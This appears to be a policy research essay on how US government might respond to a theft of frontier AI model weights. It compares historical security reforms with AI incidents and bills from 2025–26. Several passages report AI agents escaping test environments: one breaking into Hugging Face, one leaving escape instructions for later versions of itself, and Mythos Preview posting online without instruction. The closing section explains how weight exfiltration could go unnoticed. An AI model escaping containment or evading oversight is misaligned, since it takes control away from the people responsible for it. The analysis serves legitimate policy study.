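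The change in who controlled the commission therefore explains the reversal better than any change in the danger. The ruling was also unusually vulnerable, because the FCC issued it only days before a new president took office, over the incoming chairman's objections, and had no time to enforce it. A similar rule issued early in an administration that supported it might last longer.

### The warhead designs

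The events of 1999 suggest that stolen secrets alone do not make Congress act. In 1995, American intelligence officials obtained a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained designs similar to the W88, the most advanced small nuclear warhead in the US arsenal. They suspected a leak from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in the 1980s. The FBI opened an investigation in September 1995, and officials briefed the deputy national security adviser in April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China*. The public did not hear about the suspected leak until January 1999, when the press reported on it from an inquiry by a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

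The harm was hard to see, and nobody had used a weapon built from the stolen designs. In April 1999, intelligence agencies concluded that espionage had given China information on several American warheads and had "probably accelerated" its weapons programme. President Bill Clinton pointed out that China still had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, while the United States had more than 6,000.

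Political reaction was still intense. On 25 May the Cox committee reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. Its published report was 871 pages long, covered satellites and high-performance computers as well as warheads, and made 38 recommendations (Congressional Research Service, *China's Technology Acquisitions*).

Clinton had meanwhile asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led the review and delivered it in June. The Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* reprints its scathing findings. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, had received reports warning of the same weaknesses for more than 25 years. Background checks could take years, and the laboratories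 periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost. Counterintelligence officers often worked part-time and had little experience. When Clinton issued a directive on laboratory security in February 1998, the department's officials disputed and delayed it.

Rudman's panel was more careful about the spying itself. It said the evidence in most cases supported plausible inferences rather than proof, and that the damage might be unknowable. It also accused people in Congress and the executive branch of exaggeration. It did not need proof of a theft to reach its main conclusion, that the department could not reform itself and that a new, semi-autonomous agency should run the weapons programme.

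Energy Secretary Bill Richardson resisted. The AIP reported at the time that he wanted a new undersecretary instead, and that he urged senators not to build a "Berlin Wall" between the laboratories' science and their defence work. He gave way that summer, with reservations. Congress passed the law in September, Clinton signed it on 5 October, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened on 1 March 2000. The law took nine months from the first press reports, about as long as the water security law took after 9/11.

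Public exposure seems to have mattered here, as it did after the Metcalf shooting. The government had investigated the suspected theft in secret for more than three years, and the main result had been a directive that the department resisted. Congress reorganized the department's weapons programs within months of the newspaper reports. The long record of ignored warnings also helped, because legislators already had an explanation of what was wrong.

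### What the reforms did to the laboratories

The 1999 law also required the department to give lie-detector tests to people with access to its most sensitive programmes. The department issued a regulation that December, and Congress widened the testing the following year. Eventually more than 20,000 employees could face a test.

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US science academies, then reviewed the evidence for the department. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A threshold that failed only about 40 innocent people would let eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Defenders replied that the tests deter spies and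 prompt confessions. The council accepted that they might, but found little good evidence of how much.

The department at first proposed to keep the programme as it was, but in September 2003 it told Congress that it would cut the number of jobs covered to about 4,500. By then it had spent almost four years with a rule that its own scientific advisers found unsound, and it still kept part of it.

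The new agency disappointed its supporters almost immediately. In April 2000 a congressional panel found it too weak and too dependent on the Energy Department to guard nuclear secrets, according to Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security* (2000). In June, Los Alamos reported that two computer drives holding nuclear weapons information were missing, and investigators later found them behind a photocopier. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at a Tennessee site that stored weapons-grade uranium. Two years later the leaders of another panel, set up by Congress to review the agency, told legislators that the experiment of making it semi-autonomous had failed.

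The search for a culprit also did damage. The FBI focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information but never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Some Asian-American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the laboratories, which depended heavily on recruiting talented people, many of them immigrants. A commission that later studied the laboratories concluded that the department's policies risked undermining both its science and its security.

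The laboratories had been insecure for decades, and some of the reforms, such as better control of documents, were plainly overdue. But the government acted hastily and wanted to find a spy, so it also imposed costly measures that did little for security. This does not show that the laboratories would have been safer without the reforms.

### How far the laboratories resemble AI developers

Like leading AI companies, the laboratories held secrets that a rival state badly wanted and relied on scientists who valued openness and disliked security officers. The important difference is that the government owned the laboratories, paid for their work and hired contractors to run them. Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999) describes constant friction between federal officials in Washington and field offices and the contractors' employees who did the science. Congress created the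 NNSA by reorganising a government department, but it could not reorganise OpenAI or Anthropic without first taking control of them.

The law already let the government decide who could see nuclear weapons design data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, wherever that happens. No equivalent rule covers model weights.

The part of the 1999 statute most relevant to AI developers, because it resembled regulation of a private company, was among the slowest to have any effect. It let the department fine laboratory contractors up to $100,000 for each violation of its rules on protecting classified information, but the department did not finish the procedures for these fines until January 2005. In 2007 it proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, which had run Los Alamos, after police found classified material in a former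 worker's home.

The satellite half of the Cox inquiry offers a better comparison. In April 1998, The New York Times reported that prosecutors were investigating whether two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped China improve its rockets while studying a failed launch. Congress responded about six months later, in October, by moving commercial satellites onto the State Department's munitions list, which made them harder to export, and by requiring Defense Department monitors at foreign launches. These measures placed binding duties on private companies, and the harm was again a loss of knowledge.

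Unlike the victim of a theft, Hughes and Loral were accused of giving the information away through their own engineers, and legislators treated them as suspects. An AI developer would prefer to be seen as the victim of a foreign intelligence service. If it had ignored warnings, Congress might treat it more like the satellite makers, and the reviews that put leading developers at or just below SL3 would make that easier. The satellite rules also lasted much longer than the FCC's ruling. Manufacturers complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, but Congress didn't allow the government to loosen the controls until 2013.

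### How Washington has responded to distillation

The closest test in AI so far has been distillation, which copies a model's abilities but not its weights. By early 2026, American developers were calling it large-scale theft. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

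On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of deliberate campaigns against American models. In his memorandum he promised to share intelligence with developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. He also said that the administration would "explore" ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, but he placed no obligation on American developers.

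A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). As introduced, the bill gives the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities responsible and requires it to publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to add newly identified offenders to the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their assets. Developers could choose whether to provide information, and the bill sets no security standard for them.

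The introduced bill might not cover an ordinary weight theft. Its statement of purpose mentions weights, but its definition of an attack refers to "querying", which means sending a model requests and collecting the answers. A spy who copied the weight files from a server would not need to query the model. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about distillation, that the definition is too broad because it depends heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Both problems arise because the bill was written to address customers copying a model's outputs rather than intruders copying its files.

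In June, the administration came closest to addressing security at the labs themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include help with vetting staff, testing defences and improving data centre security. Such measures could make weights considerably harder to steal, but a company may refuse them without penalty.

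Punishing the copiers was also complicated. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, a White House official publicly accused another company, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's Fable. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The advisory described how the companies spread requests across many accounts, and it called for governments and companies to share information, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

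Congress's next proposal was also voluntary. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, write optional guidance for companies on stopping distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes one sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, who backed optional standards despite fearing that China will "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 per cent of what American companies spend.

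In November, the Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips in data centres abroad through a binding interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule took effect on 19 November and aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. Moonshot expected that losing this access entirely would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The government was therefore willing to bind companies quickly, but it restricted what Chinese developers could obtain rather than telling American developers how to protect their models.

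Even people who found the response too weak mostly wanted harsher treatment of the copiers. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that private defences alone cannot change the incentives of Chinese laboratories, and recommends listing them first, then escalating to sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for policy to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. On defence, the *Just Security* article asks the government to remove a legal risk for developers by assuring them that sharing security information with competitors will not break antitrust law.

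Washington would probably react more strongly to a weight theft than it has to distillation. A developer has to show its model's answers to customers, so it cannot prevent all copying of outputs without shutting down. It also has a strong commercial reason to fight distillation, and its efforts seem to be working. One person told The Business Times that better safeguards were part of the reason Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had delayed its next flagship model. If spies stole the weights themselves, officials would have better grounds to ask whether the developer had been careless.

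### Prosecutions for stealing AI secrets

Criminal cases follow the same pattern. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted text from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

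American trade secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a careless company may lose that protection. This requirement gives developers a reason to keep records of their precautions, but it falls well short of a mandate because courts apply a loose standard and the only penalty is a weaker case against the thief.

### Whether weights are a different kind of secret

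These precedents may be a poor guide if weights are more dangerous than anything stolen earlier. China needed years of engineering, and the right materials, to turn a warhead design into a weapon. Stolen personnel files are useful to a spy agency but are not a means of attack. But a state with suitable servers could run a stolen model within days and use it to break into computers. On this view, officials would treat the theft as the loss of a working weapon and respond more forcefully than they did to Salt Typhoon.

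The US government has lost cyberweapons before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers revealed that it had NSA hacking tools, and on 14 April 2017 it published several of them. One, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack that cost $10 billion by a later White House estimate. Merck and FedEx were among the American companies hit.

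The harm was quick and visible, but the US government imposed no general security duty on private companies. It charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks in 2020. It also published its procedure for deciding when to tell software makers about flaws its agencies had found. A bill to write such a procedure into law never reached a vote.

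EternalBlue is an imperfect comparison for a theft of model weights. The NSA was the victim, so there was no robbed company to regulate, and Microsoft had released a fix a month before the tools were published. No patch would protect against a stolen model that could keep finding new flaws. That danger might well frighten legislators into acting before any attack, as the loss of warhead designs did in 1999. But officials already describe the copying of AI models as a national security threat, and so far they have responded by offering to help developers and placing restrictions on China.

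The argument about weapons is stronger if someone uses the stolen model. An attack that closed hospitals or stopped a pipeline would cause visible disruption, which theft alone does not, and would give the government reasons to act whether or not weights differ from other secrets. Even then, the government might regulate hospitals or pipelines instead of AI developers, as the TSA regulated pipelines after the Colonial attack, unless investigators could trace the attack to the stolen model and the model to a developer that had failed to guard it.

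## What AI security incidents have led to so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so there is no direct evidence of how Washington would respond to one. But several other serious security incidents have involved AI since November 2025. Some drew almost no official attention, and one was followed within days by a bill in Congress. None has produced a binding security rule. Comparing them gives some idea of what, besides seriousness, would make a weight theft lead to such a rule.

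### Why some events change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, gave the term its usual definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, and the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials to deal with it quietly.

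Birkland found that such an event leads to little change unless organised people are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better protection after each large earthquake, but fewer did so after hurricanes. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were already well organised, and Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the spill.

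A weight theft would fit only part of Birkland's definition. It would be sudden and rare, and it would suggest worse harm to come. But the developer, and perhaps the FBI, could know about it long before the public did.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why even a well-known problem may not lead to new policy. Kingdon interviewed people who made health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that three "streams" run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly,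 and people who have been waiting with a proposal can get it adopted.

The history of the electricity grid fits this account well. The 2003 blackout drew attention to a problem for which Congress already had a draft solution, but a dispute over a petrol additive delayed political agreement for almost two years. Kingdon's framework has the weakness that it can explain nearly any outcome afterwards, since one can always say that a stream was missing. It is more useful when independent evidence about a stream exists, such as a bill with a known date.

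In a 2026 study, Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, identified four factors that affect how well governments can use an AI crisis to improve regulation. The first is whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as part of a larger threat. The second is authority that others accept as legitimate, so that someone can decide quickly. Governments also need existing ways to turn decisions into action, such as legal mandates and emergency procedures, and enough of the important actors must have incentives to keep the reform going after the crisis.

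Chatham House drew these factors from three crises. After the financial crash of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the institutions and expertise to act, and lasting banking rules followed. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and led Britain to centralise its response to cyber emergencies. It changed little internationally because no international body had jurisdiction. COVID-19 did far more damage than either but produced few lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the emphasis on existing pathways is consistent with the American record, in which regulators that already had legal authority acted years before those that had to wait for Congress.

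The study is mainly about international agreements, so not all of it applies to American rules. Chatham House considers a crisis least likely to produce good international governance when its origins are disputed or governments can blame one another. A Chinese theft of an American model would probably meet both conditions. That would make a treaty less likely, but it might not prevent a domestic mandate. Anger at a foreign enemy helped Congress to legislate after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

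### Three incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a state-backed Chinese hacking campaign in which Claude had done most of the tactical work. The news made front pages, but according to the August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the urgency was gone within a month, and the largest response from Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

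A hostile state did real harm in the campaign, and a company with detailed knowledge of it had described it publicly. But the framing drew attention to China rather than to Anthropic, which had caught the hackers and cut them off. It was also unclear what a new rule for developers would have required, because the hackers had misused the service as customers and had not broken into Anthropic.

The second case did more damage but received less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI carried out about three-quarters of the work, according to the essay. The attackers took hundreds of millions of records, including the files of domestic violence victims, and gained administrative control of Jalisco state's computer systems. In May, the industrial security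 company Dragos reported that they had also breached a large municipal water utility. Claude had identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to find them.

The breaches prompted little policy reaction in Washington. The victims were foreign, and no American agency was responsible for protecting them. Details also came out slowly, from security companies that few legislators follow, so the breaches did not meet Birkland's condition that everyone learn of the event at once.

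The third case began in mid-July 2026, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agent was a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, whose hacking ability it had been testing. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections for future tests, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Three similar cases involving Anthropic came to light soon afterwards, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August.

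This incident drew a much larger official reaction than the one in Mexico, though it did much less known damage. On 3 August the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, writing that the incident raised serious questions about how rigorously the company secured and monitored its test environments. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its data on the incident. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs inside the company, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions of itself on how to get out.

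Judged by Chatham House's factors, the July intrusion was strong on framing but weak on the others. OpenAI had presented the intrusion as new, and officials could easily hold the company responsible because it had chosen to run the test and failed to contain it. Many officials could demand answers, but no federal agency had an established procedure for ordering developers to isolate their models. The incentives also conflicted. Members of both parties wanted to respond, but they disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws, and the White House preferred voluntary arrangements.

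### Attention, inquiries, bills and rules

Not every official reaction to an incident is regulation, so the table separates five kinds of reaction: attention, inquiries, bills, voluntary frameworks and binding rules. Only a binding rule could be a mandate. Attention means press coverage and public statements, and an inquiry is a hearing or a formal demand for information. A bill is only a proposal until Congress passes it, and a voluntary framework carries no penalty.

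| Incident | Attention | Inquiry | Bill | Voluntary framework | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Front-page news, soon over | One hearing, shared with other subjects | None | None | None |
| Breaches of Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Little in the United States | None | None | None | None |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026, and similar cases | Heavy and sustained | House request for a briefing; letter from 15 state attorneys general | Shutdown bill; push for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | Accord of 29 September, though the link is uncertain | None |

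The accord is the hardest development to classify. On 29 September President Donald Trump issued an executive order on what he calls "super intelligence", and six companies joined the government in an agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the heads of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set dates for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to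 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The summer's incidents probably made the companies more willing to sign. But the administration had favoured voluntary cooperation since at least June, when Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing, so it might well have sought an accord anyway.

Some states have binding rules for frontier developers, but incidents do not explain them well. California's law requires large developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, but the legislature passed it before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign. Illinois enacted a similar law in July, too soon after the Hugging Face intrusion for legislators to have written it in response.

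### The shutdown bill

On 23 July, days after the Hugging Face hack became public, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. They cited the hack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Companies could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

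This is the clearest example of an AI incident leading to a bill. But as Roll Call describes it, the bill would not require developers to secure their weights, and the switch would be of little use after a theft because it would not affect a copy on a thief's servers. CISA might define weight theft as a covered incident. The government could then shut down the legitimate service while the stolen model kept running.

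The bill had not become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter article published on 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), identified three serious proposals on frontier AI, and the bill was not among them. This suggests that legislators had turned their attention to broader bills.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as the shutdown bill. Most of it predated the Hugging Face intrusion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader draft on 4 June. That draft ran to 269 pages, and the new bill contained its core provisions on overseeing frontier models, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast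 for Congress, and the intrusion may have helped, but the proposal was already in Kingdon's policy stream before the intrusion happened.

Unlike the shutdown bill, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights directly. It would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

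The act would also treat unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident". A developer would have to report one to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The reports would be confidential. Congress would receive only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2028.

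How strictly developers would have to protect weights would depend on later decisions. The statute does not specify a security level, so a developer might comply by promising only the protection it already had. Two provisions could prevent this. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The statute defines safeguards as adequate if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Verifiers might therefore disagree about whether the benefits of a model that could help build weapons were large enough to justify protecting it only at SL3.

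Even if Congress passed the July text immediately after a theft, developers would have at least a year before they needed a framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements through notice and comment. The duty would bind developers, but it would take effect too late to help with the emergency that prompted it.

Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce a faster power, to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so badly guarded weights could arguably qualify. But the Secretary would have to show a present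 or impending danger of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, which might be difficult before a theft.

Each order would have to state the conditions under which the Secretary would lift it. Those conditions could include better protection for the weights, which would make a suspension close to an emergency security mandate. The bill does not explicitly say that an order can include such a condition, and a developer could challenge it in court. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it might rule out some improvised responses.

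After the intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for a committee session in September to amend it and proposed new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The incident seems to have prompted this proposal. A weight theft might similarly lead legislators to add a specific security standard to a bill that already mentions the subject.

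Progress in the House was slow. The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

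By 4 December Trahan had issued a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not mention weight security, so it is unclear from their article whether the July provisions on weights survive in the revision.

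### The other proposals

The American AI Security Act followed on 18 September. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed that developers give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. On that description, the bill concerns what a model can do and would not require the developer to guard its weights or to fix any weak security that testers noticed. The bill had not become law by early December and, like the shutdown bill, is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues single out.

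Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The reported terms do not expressly cover model weights. A court or regulator might interpret a duty to prevent catastrophe as including a duty to prevent theft, but developers could reasonably argue that designing a product safely is different from securing the facility where it is stored.

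The senators had published no text by 14 September, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. In December, the three leading proposals were the revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills, and the senators' draft was not among them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

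All these proposals will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, but sponsors can introduce the same text again. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings after Democrats take control of Congress in January. If a theft happened in 2027, Congress would already have several finished drafts to use, at least one of which has included weight security.

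### The argument over mandates

On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government standards for advanced AI, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

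The letter is mainly about models that escape human control and does not mention weight theft. A standard written to keep models under control could leave weights poorly protected against human spies. But the signatories are organised, as Birkland thought advocates needed to be, and they could adapt their demand quickly after a theft.

The White House holds that AI companies will cooperate without a legal threat. At the launch of the September accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for this approach is speed. Six of the most important companies accepted dates for audits and controls about two months after signing, while the House had not voted on any of the competing bills.

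Opponents of detailed mandates also argue that technical rules become outdated. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports technological development, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing independent verifiers rather than writing technical standards into law, reasoning that model capabilities and best practices keep changing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, warning against making smaller companies navigate "unnecessary federal red tape". These arguments favor limiting who must comply and how much the law specifies, but both FAI and Franklin support a bill that would place binding duties on the largest developers. OpenAI has also asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems.

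The case for relying on voluntary measures alone is weaker. A company that misses a date in the accord faces no penalty, and one whose auditor finds poor security can decline to fix it because of the cost. Pipeline operators spent almost twenty years under a similar arrangement before the Colonial Pipeline attack. The accord may still matter after a theft, because officials could make its control standards compulsory if they had the legal power. The TSA turned its own guidelines into a directive within three weeks of the Colonial attack.

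The most persistent political obstacle has been whether federal law should override state AI laws, a question that has little to do with security. The June draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called such preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The coalition, on the other side politically, also opposed weakening state laws. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. That may win over more Democrats and some conservatives, but it removes what many companies most wanted from a federal law.

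### Trusted sources and visible harm

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes much of the difference between these incidents to presentation. It says the Hugging Face case attracted wide attention partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the authority to judge, told people that it mattered. Anthropic never issued a dedicated public alert about the Mexican breaches. In April it also disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what it believed to be the first ransomware operation that AI had automated from start to finish, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

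The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that followed no incident, is further evidence for this view. Rep. Whitesides says it responds directly to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The Commerce Department's June letter restricting Anthropic's models also followed a report from Amazon researchers about a weakness, rather than any known attack.

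The rival view is that governments act when ordinary people can see the harm, as they could when petrol stations ran dry in 2021. The Mexican case counts against a simple version of this view, since stolen tax files and a breached water utility are more tangible than anything that happened at Hugging Face. But most Americans could not see that harm, and it fell on people who do not vote in American elections. The case shows that serious harm abroad is not enough to make the US government act, but it does not rule out that visible harm matters.

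The Chinese hacking campaign is a counterexample to the explanation that presentation by a trusted source made the difference. Anthropic announced the campaign prominently and the press covered it heavily, but it led to only one hearing. The July intrusion also differed from the earlier cases in ways unrelated to publicity. The models had acted without a human attacker, the responsible company was American and easy to identify, and several similar disclosures followed within three weeks. OpenAI's model had also found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which the essay acknowledges made the case more serious. There are too few incidents to separate these explanations properly.

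The two views may describe different stages. A credible source seems to be enough to get an incident attention, inquiries and even bills. No AI incident has yet led to more than that, and none has caused disruption that large numbers of Americans experienced directly. The lack of visible harm might explain why, although a regulator with a plausible legal basis can sometimes bind companies without such harm, as the FCC briefly did with its ruling on Salt Typhoon. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan said that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident".

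If that incident were a weight theft, the most credible source would usually be the developer that lost the weights. OpenAI could present the Hugging Face intrusion partly as evidence of how capable its models were. A developer that had let a foreign state copy its best model would have much less reason to publicize the theft.

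## Whether a weight theft would be detected, disclosed and felt

A theft of model weights can lead to new rules only if the developer or an intelligence agency detects it. Someone would probably also have to make it public, because although officials could act on a theft they learned of in secret, the American record gives little reason to expect that. FERC knew about the Metcalf shooting for ten months before it ordered a security standard. The government knew for nine years that Chinese hackers had been inside gas pipeline companies and imposed no requirements on the operators in response.

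### Why copying may go unnoticed

A copied file stays where it was, and the model goes on answering customers. The developer can notice only the intruder or the transfer.

Stealing weights means moving a lot of data, but a patient thief can send it slowly enough to be inconspicuous. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that out at one megabyte per second, roughly the traffic of a high-definition video stream, would take about 12 days. A tight limit on outbound data from the machines that hold the weights, like the one Anthropic describes, makes this much harder, but it does not stop an insider from carrying out a drive. Developers also routinely copy weights between data centres, so one more copy may not look strange, particularly at a supplier with weaker controls.

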